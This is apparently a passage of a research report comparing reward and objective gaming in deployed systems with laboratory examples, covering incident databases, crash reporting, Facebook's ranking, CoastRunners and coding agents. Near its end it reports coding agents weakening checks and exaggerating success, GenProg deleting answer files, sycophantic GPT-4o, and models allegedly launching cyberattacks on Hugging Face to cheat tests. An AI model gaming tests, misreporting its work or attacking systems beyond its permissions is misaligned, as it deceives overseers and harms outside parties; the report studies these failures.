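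The US crash reports are different because companies must file them. Under a standing order from NHTSA, 106 named companies report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The companies fill in the forms themselves. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates 9,574 submissions a year, including updates. About 5,400 crashes a year would involve automated driving systems, and the rest would involve driver assistance.

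### How the AI Incident Database codes causes

Of the schemes used to label the AI Incident Database, the one most concerned with technical causes is called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor illustrate it with a 2017 incident in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator works in three stages:

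1. Identify the system's goal, here translation, which news reports nearly always reveal.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and use them, along with technical knowledge, to work out the likely method, here a neural network.
3. Infer the technical causes of the failure, here biased and limited training data.

Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. They can also add comments, and they can create new labels because the list of causes is not fixed.

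This is a reasonable way to work with thin evidence, and it shows which labels are guesses. Expert annotators labeled 41 incidents in the first round, and just over half of their labels were only "potential". But annotators who rely on earlier incidents could keep missing the same problems. If nobody has recorded a gamed objective for a recommender, the next annotator has less reason to consider one.

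### How many entries involve a gamed objective

None of the four collections publishes a count of incidents caused by a wrong or gamed objective. The AI Incident Database does publish totals for its most common labels, and these put some limits on the answer:

| Scheme | Nearest label | Incidents with that label |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | None among the five most common causes | At most 36 "known" and 15 "potential" |
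| MIT risk categories | "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" | At most 8 of 988 |
| Older CSET scheme | "Specification" | 45 of 100 |

A label missing from any of the lists on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page can't be more common than the fifth most common cause on that list, so each list's GMF limit is the frequency of its fifth cause.

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 261 incidents in the domain of AI safety, failures and limitations, and 253 in one of its subdomains, lack of capability or robustness. If every incident's subdomain belongs to its domain, the other four subdomains contain eight incidents in total, so the one that mentions reward hacking contains at most eight.

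The older scheme comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines "Specification" as behavior that did not align with the true intentions of the designer or operator. That definition covers far more than gaming, including unintended mistranslations and crashes. The scheme also allows an incident to have several causes. CSET's later scheme focuses on kinds of harm, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had labels from it.

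The share could be under 1% or as high as 45%, depending on the label, and neither figure measures gaming. One of the few incidents in the MIT subdomain, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, is OpenAI's experiment with the boat that circled for points, which was not a commercial case. The database labels it "post-deployment" and lists OpenAI as the harmed party.

For a proper count, annotators would have to apply the four tests for a documented case to each incident. They would also have to distinguish incidents caused by a bad objective from those caused by bad perception, and be free to answer "unknown". Two people should code each incident independently.

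Labeling all 1,618 incidents would be feasible. Pittaras and McGregor estimate that each incident takes three to five minutes once suitable labels exist, and 20 to 30 minutes while annotators are still inventing them. The total would be about 135 hours at five minutes each, or 810 hours at 30. Finding the documents would take much longer, and for many incidents no public document exists. The result would still be the share of reported incidents that involve objective gaming, which could be very different from the share of deployed systems that game their objectives.

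### The Facebook entry and the four tests

Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 164*. The entry consists of a one-sentence description, some labels and a link to a single article, the one by Hagey and Horwitz. Against the four tests, the article does much better than the entry:

| Test | The entry's own text | The linked article |
|---|---|---|
| A document establishes the objective | Names the metric but gives no weights | Gives the point values from internal documents |
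| The system met the metric | No information | The fall in comments slowed and daily use mostly improved |
| The purpose failed, and it is clear whose it was | Mentions the friends-and-family aim and the spread of outrage | Quotes Zuckerberg's stated aim and researchers' memos |
| Pursuit of the objective caused the failure | An allegation credited to company researchers | Describes early tests in which reducing downstream scoring limited false content |

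The article satisfies the first three tests and part of the fourth. The database's labels capture almost none of what the article reports. The entry lists GMF as one of its coding schemes but shows no GMF labels. Software first classified the incident as pollution of the information ecosystem. By November 2026, the label had changed to exposure to toxic content, as the Japanese version of the entry, *インシデント 164*, shows. Both labels describe what people saw on Facebook but omit the score that caused it to appear.

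The entry also omits Facebook's business motive and Zuckerberg's refusal to accept a material loss of engagement, although the article covers both. It does not link to the later disclosures about the angry reaction. It gives a single date, October 1, 2018, although the ranking rule operated for years.

### Why gaming rarely becomes an incident

Most database entries begin with a journalist or an editor taking an interest. Atherton writes that the summer 2026 additions include a cluster of reports from Kosovo, and that such clusters can result from the editors' own searches and backlogs. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incidents into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage while others lose it, though a theme can lose coverage without becoming less harmful. MIT reports that the most common purpose of the AI systems in its tracker is making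 deepfake videos, which means that much of the record concerns what people deliberately do with AI.

Malfunctions are easier to report than bad objectives because they have a beginning, an end and an obvious fix. In 2022, journalists learned of a bug that had caused Facebook's feed to promote posts it should have demoted. The AI Incident Database links at least four articles to that bug and one to the engagement score. The difference partly reflects which articles people submitted, since the engagement score received plenty of coverage elsewhere.

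Another limitation of the OECD's monitor is that it adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate events. Hagey and Horwitz's article appeared more than three years after Facebook changed its ranking.

Harm spread thinly across many people is even less likely to make the news. At the German petrol stations, an extra €2 or so per tank would cost drivers about €2 million over a million fill-ups, but no single driver would lose enough to interest a reporter. A lawful price increase may also not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers injury, disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

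Companies usually keep their objectives secret, so even a well-reported failure may have no known cause. Successful gaming also raises the metric the company tracks. The Bing bug looked like a major success by the measures executives cared about, and an alarm set to detect falling revenue would not have gone off.

### How each case came to light

None of the main cases depended on an incident database for its evidence. They became public in other ways, each with its own weakness:

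| Case | Main route to disclosure | What remained hidden or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's engagement score | Leaked documents | Results of the broadest planned experiment |
| YouTube's click objective | The company's own posts | Any experiment behind the change |
| Criteo's ad bidder | A paper by the company's researchers | How many sales the ads caused |
| Skewed job and housing ads | Outsiders' experiments with paid ads | The skew of the average real ad |
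| Meta's scam ads | Leaked documents | How much personalization added |
| German petrol prices | Price records required by law | The software and who used it |
| The 2010 flash crash | Regulators' access to trading records | The sell program's share of the blame |
| Chinese delivery deadlines | Interviews with riders | The data used to train the software |
| Uber and Cruise crashes | Official investigation and company-commissioned reports | How the planners weighed risk |
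| GPT-4o's flattery and Cursor's agent | Company postmortems | Reward weights and the number of people affected |

Companies mostly volunteered cases that had hurt them and that they had already fixed. YouTube, Criteo, OpenAI and Cursor all described a metric or reward that was working against their interests. The documents on Facebook's score and Meta's scam ads came from leaks, and in those cases fixing the problem threatened engagement or revenue. Without the leaks, gaming would look more like a problem that companies find and solve by themselves.

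Company accounts are still the best source on cause, because the company can change the reward and watch the behavior change. Leaks are better evidence of what managers knew and what they refused to give up, but whoever leaks or reports the documents chooses which ones the public sees.

Investigators with legal powers can obtain logs and thresholds that companies would not otherwise publish. They usually investigate after a conspicuous event, such as a death or a market collapse. The European Commission's examination of TikTok's internal data is an exception because it concerned everyday use.

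The German price records cover every station, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so researchers could find a pattern that even an honest postmortem by one station might have missed.

### What the reporting duties capture

NHTSA's order, in its current form since June 2025, would have caught both of the serious crashes described earlier. Companies have five days to report a crash if an automated car hits a pedestrian or anyone dies, goes to a hospital or needs a tow truck. (For driver-assistance systems, a tow alone isn't enough.)

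NHTSA's order applies only to crashes, so it would not cover Tesla's rolling stops or any Waymo car that passed a school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA declined to add near-misses, citing the burden on companies. The order also no longer requires a report when another vehicle bumps an automated car and causes damage of $1,000 or less. The reports would therefore undercount the bumps that needless braking can cause, which matters for a rule like Uber's braking delay.

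Companies also don't have to explain the planner's objective in a crash report. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, they can ask to keep confidential the crash narrative, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. They don't have to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from these reports alone. NHTSA regards the order as an early warning and can demand more information in a follow-up investigation. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

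Other legal requirements cover some of the remaining cases. The EU's risk assessments for recommender systems and China's registry of algorithms can reveal a system's objective even if no accident has occurred, though companies may describe their own software favorably.

Rules that apply only to the most powerful general-purpose models would cover the chatbots and little else on the list. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* warns that many policies predict harm from a model's broad capabilities, often estimated from computing power, although single-purpose systems cause many of the recorded harms. Feed rankers, ad bidders and dispatch programs are all single-purpose systems.

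The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports that people submit directly to its monitor. The rulings and decisions would be especially useful for studying systems' objectives, because courts and regulators can compel companies to produce documents that news articles usually lack.

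## How the deployed cases compare with the well-known laboratory examples

Outsiders often need a leak or a court order to learn what objective a company gave its system. Laboratory researchers write the objective themselves, can usually watch what happens, and have little reason to hide the result. Most discussions of objective gaming therefore start from laboratory examples. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found that most of the clear examples came from toy environments and only some from deployed systems. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) also complain that few studies look at realistic applications, though their own applications were simulated.

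### The boat, the falling creatures and the highway ramp

In the best-known example, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

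Circling paid because the targets kept coming back. Suppose the game had instead rewarded each change in Φ, the boat's position along the course. In the simplest version, the total reward for a series of moves is

$$\sum_t \left(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t\right) = \Phi_{\text{end}}-\Phi_{\text{start}}$$

which is zero for a boat that ends up where it started. Researchers call this kind of reward potential-based. Krakovna and colleagues note that adding intermediate rewards without this property can change which behavior scores best.

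Another famous example appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories about programs that improve through copying, random variation and selection. In 1994 Karl Sims used this method on virtual creatures made of connected blocks, selecting those with the highest average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or snake-like movement, but they became tall and rigid and fell over. A rigid tower that falls sideways moves its midpoint by half its height, so a 20-meter tower would average one meter per second. The remedy was to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

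In a later experiment on evolving simulated creatures to jump, Krcah had to fix the scoring rule more than once. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked off and fell headfirst, which swung the bottom of the pole into the air. Their scores rose almost tenfold, which looked like a breakthrough until Krcah watched them move.

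*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied how gaming changes as software becomes more capable. In one traffic simulation, a learning program controlled cars joining a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes, but they rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, so that the much more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down.

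Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all ten drive at 20 meters per second. If it stays there, the other nine drive at 25 and the average speed of all ten rises to 22.5, even though the tenth car never reaches its destination.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In five of the nine, more capable agents did worse on the researchers' true goal, and in four of those the change was sudden. Even where gaming occurred, the proxy and the true goal were usually positively correlated, though the highway ramp task was an exception, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand could have been falsely reassured.

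Whether two of the five cases are failures depends on what counts as the true goal. In the glucose simulation, the agent reduced the patient's health risk as instructed, and failed only because the researchers had defined the true goal as low cost. In the pandemic simulation, the agent kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the true goal also included limiting the political damage from acting early. A patient or a health minister might well prefer what the agent did. Several of the deployed cases are hard to classify because it is similarly unclear whose goal counts as the true one.

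### Whether more capable models game more

If the highway result holds generally, better software should game its objectives more. Later work on language models partly supports this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made one model from the other through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The extra training raised the gaming rate in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, perhaps because much of the training involved code.

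Some of the increase may reflect ability more than inclination, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to game it. Letting finished models reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

These tests imitate deployment but affected no real customers. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a data-entry agent finds an empty file where an article should be and can invent a summary of the missing article.

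*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models game their objectives more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests, showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models. *SpecBench* found less gaming in more capable models. So greater capability doesn't seem to make more frequent gaming inevitable, and a developer's training methods probably matter a lot. Rogero is more confident that gaming becomes more sophisticated as models improve.

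### Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps the standard public list of examples, which combines older collections with submissions. It had about 60 entries in 2020. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she said there were over 70 examples. A copy of the list posted under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation* has 69 entries, the newest from 2023.

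The breakdown below puts each of those 69 entries in the first category that fits:

1. Deployed product: customers or the public were already using the system.
2. Language model: the system generated text in research.
3. Physical device: the system was a real robot or electronic circuit.
4. Simulation: the system acted in a game or in a simulated or learned model of the world.
5. Other software: none of the above.

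| Setting | Entries | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed product | 4 | 6% | Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a user |
| Language model | 4 | 6% | A summarizer produced gibberish that scored well |
| Physical device | 3 | 4% | A Lego robot stayed on its path by reversing along a straight section |
| Simulation | 52 | 75% | The boat race |
| Other software | 6 | 9% | A repair tool made a sorting program return an empty list |

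A few entries don't make clear whether the robot was physical or simulated. The table counts those as simulated, so the share of physical devices could be a few percentage points higher.

The four entries about deployed products are weak examples of gaming. Two describe conversations with Bing, and a third describes Galactica, a Meta language model that made up scientific papers. Krakovna told AI Impacts that deciding whether a language model's failure is gaming or a lack of ability is a judgment call. The fourth is about the video game Elite Dangerous, where computer-controlled enemies acquired overpowered weapons. An older copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, quotes an explanation that attributes the weapons to a networking problem, which would make this a malfunction.

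Hadshar cites a stronger deployed case, a healthcare screening system trained to predict the cost of patients' care. Because less money is spent on Black patients, who have unequal access to care, the system rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system predicted cost, as it was trained to do, but cost was a bad proxy for illness.

### The eight deployed cases side by side

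None of this report's eight deployed cases appears in the 69-entry copy, though some happened too late to be included. The advertising row below covers Criteo's bidder, because the evidence that the software found the gap is clearer there than in the other advertising cases.

| Case | Objective | Origin of the gap | Whose intention it defeated | What the operator knew | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
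|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed | Predicted comments, reshares and reactions | Written in by designers; publishers supplied more | Users, and Facebook's stated public aim | Its researchers reported problems from 2018 | Lower weights for some signals and topics | Strong on the objective, moderate on cause |
| YouTube's click-based recommender | Clicks | Supplied by uploaders, then rewarded by learning software | Viewers and YouTube | Many viewers left videos unfinished | Switched to viewing time | Fairly good, from company accounts |
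| Criteo's ad bidder | Clicks that earn credit for a sale | Found by the optimizer | Advertisers | Its researchers saw wasteful bids | New bidding rule | Strong, from a live experiment |
| German petrol pricing | Profit | Unknown, possibly learned | Drivers, and the purpose of competition law | Unknown | None on record | Good on margins, weak on learned collusion |
| Flash crash sell program | Sell at 9% of recent trading volume | Written in by designers | Regulators, perhaps the seller | An earlier sale of similar size had taken hours | Exchanges canceled extreme trades | Strong on the rule, disputed on its share of the blame |
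| Chinese delivery deadlines | Less lateness and distance | Mixed: company decisions, and probably riders' speeding | Riders and other road users | Unclear before 2020; platforms later removed some violations from their data | Longer limits, pauses at red lights | Good on rule-breaking, weaker on the loop |
| Uber and Cruise cars | Fewer false alarms; leaving traffic | Written in by designers, combined with misperception | Pedestrians, and the companies' own safety aims | Uber chose the delay; Cruise's reasons are redacted | Uber dropped the delay; Cruise issued a recall | Strong on events, weaker on motive |
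| GPT-4o and Cursor's agent | User ratings; a training reward | Found by the optimizer, probably so for GPT-4o | The companies and their users | Some testers had doubts about GPT-4o; Cursor noticed fewer edits | Rollback; changed rewards | Moderate for GPT-4o, good for Cursor |

### The case for treating laboratory examples as representative

In every row, as in the boat race, people chose a measurable objective that left out part of what somebody wanted, and software pursued it. Some cases resemble the laboratory examples much more closely. During the flash crash, each time fast traders resold the same contract, it added to trading volume again, just as CoastRunners awarded points for the same target each time it reappeared. Cursor's agent issued broken commands to avoid the penalty for failing, much as one program on Krakovna's list pauses Tetris forever to avoid losing and another dies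 at the end of the first level of Road Runner to avoid losing in the second. An engineer who knew those examples would have had good reason to check what reward Cursor's agent received for not finishing a task.

Some behavior in commercial products would fit on the list as it stands. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a model with a reward meant to produce a "Nerdy" personality, and that reward gave higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those replies to train new models, which learned to mention the creatures too.

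But a shared structure is little evidence of how often things go wrong. Nearly all software that optimizes something uses a proxy, including software that works well. Of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues deliberately made faulty, four did not reduce performance on the true goal.

The highway experiment also suggests that a gap between the objective and the intended goal can stay hidden until optimization becomes strong enough. The deployed cases hardly test this. Petrol margins didn't rise until about a year after stations adopted the software, which fits a strategy that takes time to learn, but outsiders can't see what changed. Facebook's weights favored quarrels from the start, and the 9% rule would have worked the same way on a much slower computer. None of the eight records compares weaker and stronger versions of an optimizer pursuing the same objective, as Pan and colleagues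 did.

Krakovna and colleagues also argue that simulator bugs are relevant to real systems, although many people dismiss them because the real world has no simulator. They attribute the bugs to designers' false assumptions, which are also common in real systems. The designers of a traffic system, for example, might assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. Two deployed cases involved false assumptions. Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers, and a Meituan rider on a scooter received walking directions. But these were ordinary design errors that neither system found by searching for a higher score, so they support only part of the argument.

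### The case against

Going by their descriptions, only about 20 of the 52 simulation entries involve a bug or a physics error, so the list doesn't support the common objection that laboratory agents mostly exploit faults in a simulator. In most of the other entries, including the boat, the agent scores well on a badly chosen measure without exploiting any fault. In one, an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned rewards for approaching a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to circle the goal.

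A better reason for doubt is that in five of the eight deployed cases, the outcome depended on how publishers, uploaders, riders, rival petrol stations or other traders responded. The boat didn't need to change anyone's behavior to score well. A company that tested the same software alone in a simulator would miss those responses. A few laboratory examples do involve other people, such as the simulated robot hand that fooled a human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

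Deployed gaming is also harder to see. Anyone who watches the boat for half a minute can tell that it isn't racing. Facebook couldn't check its news feed this way because each user sees a different one, and it needed surveys and data analysis to find out what its score was rewarding. Laboratory researchers can also miss gaming if they look only at the score, as Krcah's somersaulting creatures show, but they can easily go back and watch the behavior.

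Gaps in deployed systems can also emerge quickly. The flash crash program finished in about 20 minutes, and OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

The most important difference, which the laboratory examples don't show, is that the operator sometimes benefits from the gaming. A researcher who wants a walking creature has every reason to change a score that rewards falling over, and YouTube, Criteo, OpenAI and Cursor likewise wanted their problems fixed. But Facebook, the petrol stations and the delivery companies all benefited from what their software did, at least for a time, and those problems were fixed only partly or not at all.

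Laboratory examples can also make human feedback look like an easier remedy than it is. In 2016, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from going in circles, which is plausible because nearly everyone agrees on the purpose of a boat race. ChatGPT's users agree less on what makes a good reply, and their feedback probably helped make GPT-4o overly flattering.

Both laboratory collections favor striking stories. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna's list is for behavior that is clearly a hack, which leaves out solutions that are merely poor. A score that made a product 2% worse would be unlikely to appear in either. The 75% share for simulations therefore reflects which stories researchers found worth submitting and doesn't show where gaming usually happens. The eight deployed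 cases aren't a random sample either.

Gaming may still be common in laboratories, even though the well-known examples are a selected set. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between the score and the intended goal is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers, and that most such stories have spread only by word of mouth.

### Coding agents

Coding agents resemble the laboratory examples more than the other deployed systems do. They learn by trial and error, and automated tests score their work much as a game scores a player. Lehman and colleagues describe an ancestor of sorts called GenProg, which evolved repairs for faulty programs and kept those that passed the most tests. Besides the empty list that counted as sorted, GenProg found these solutions:

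- When a test compared a program's output with files of correct answers, one candidate deleted the files. The faulty test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its competitors.
- When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none.

Agents that write special cases into customers' code to satisfy a faulty test behave much like the systems in the laboratory examples. In both settings, gaming usually goes against the developer's wishes, so the developer has a reason to fix it.

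But a coding agent works for people who may not check its work, and unlike the boat, it can give a false account of what it did. Rogero describes an analysis of real coding sessions in which the research organization Transluce found high rates of agents exaggerating their success and weakening the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. This is better evidence about actual use than a test designed to elicit this behavior, though it doesn't show how many customers suffered a loss.

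In July 2026, gaming during an evaluation harmed people outside the laboratory. According to Rogero, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. The models had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months, and OpenAI found out only when the system crashed. This fits the warning by Krakovna and colleagues about overlooked security holes much better than anything in the table does, because the weaknesses the models found while trying to score higher were in real infrastructure.

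Developers' interests are also more complicated than those of a researcher whose boat-racing agent misbehaves. In June 2026, Cursor used another model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and judged that Claude had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. A developer that advertises its benchmark results benefits from those shortcuts, even though they don't help a customer with a new problem, which has no known answer to retrieve.
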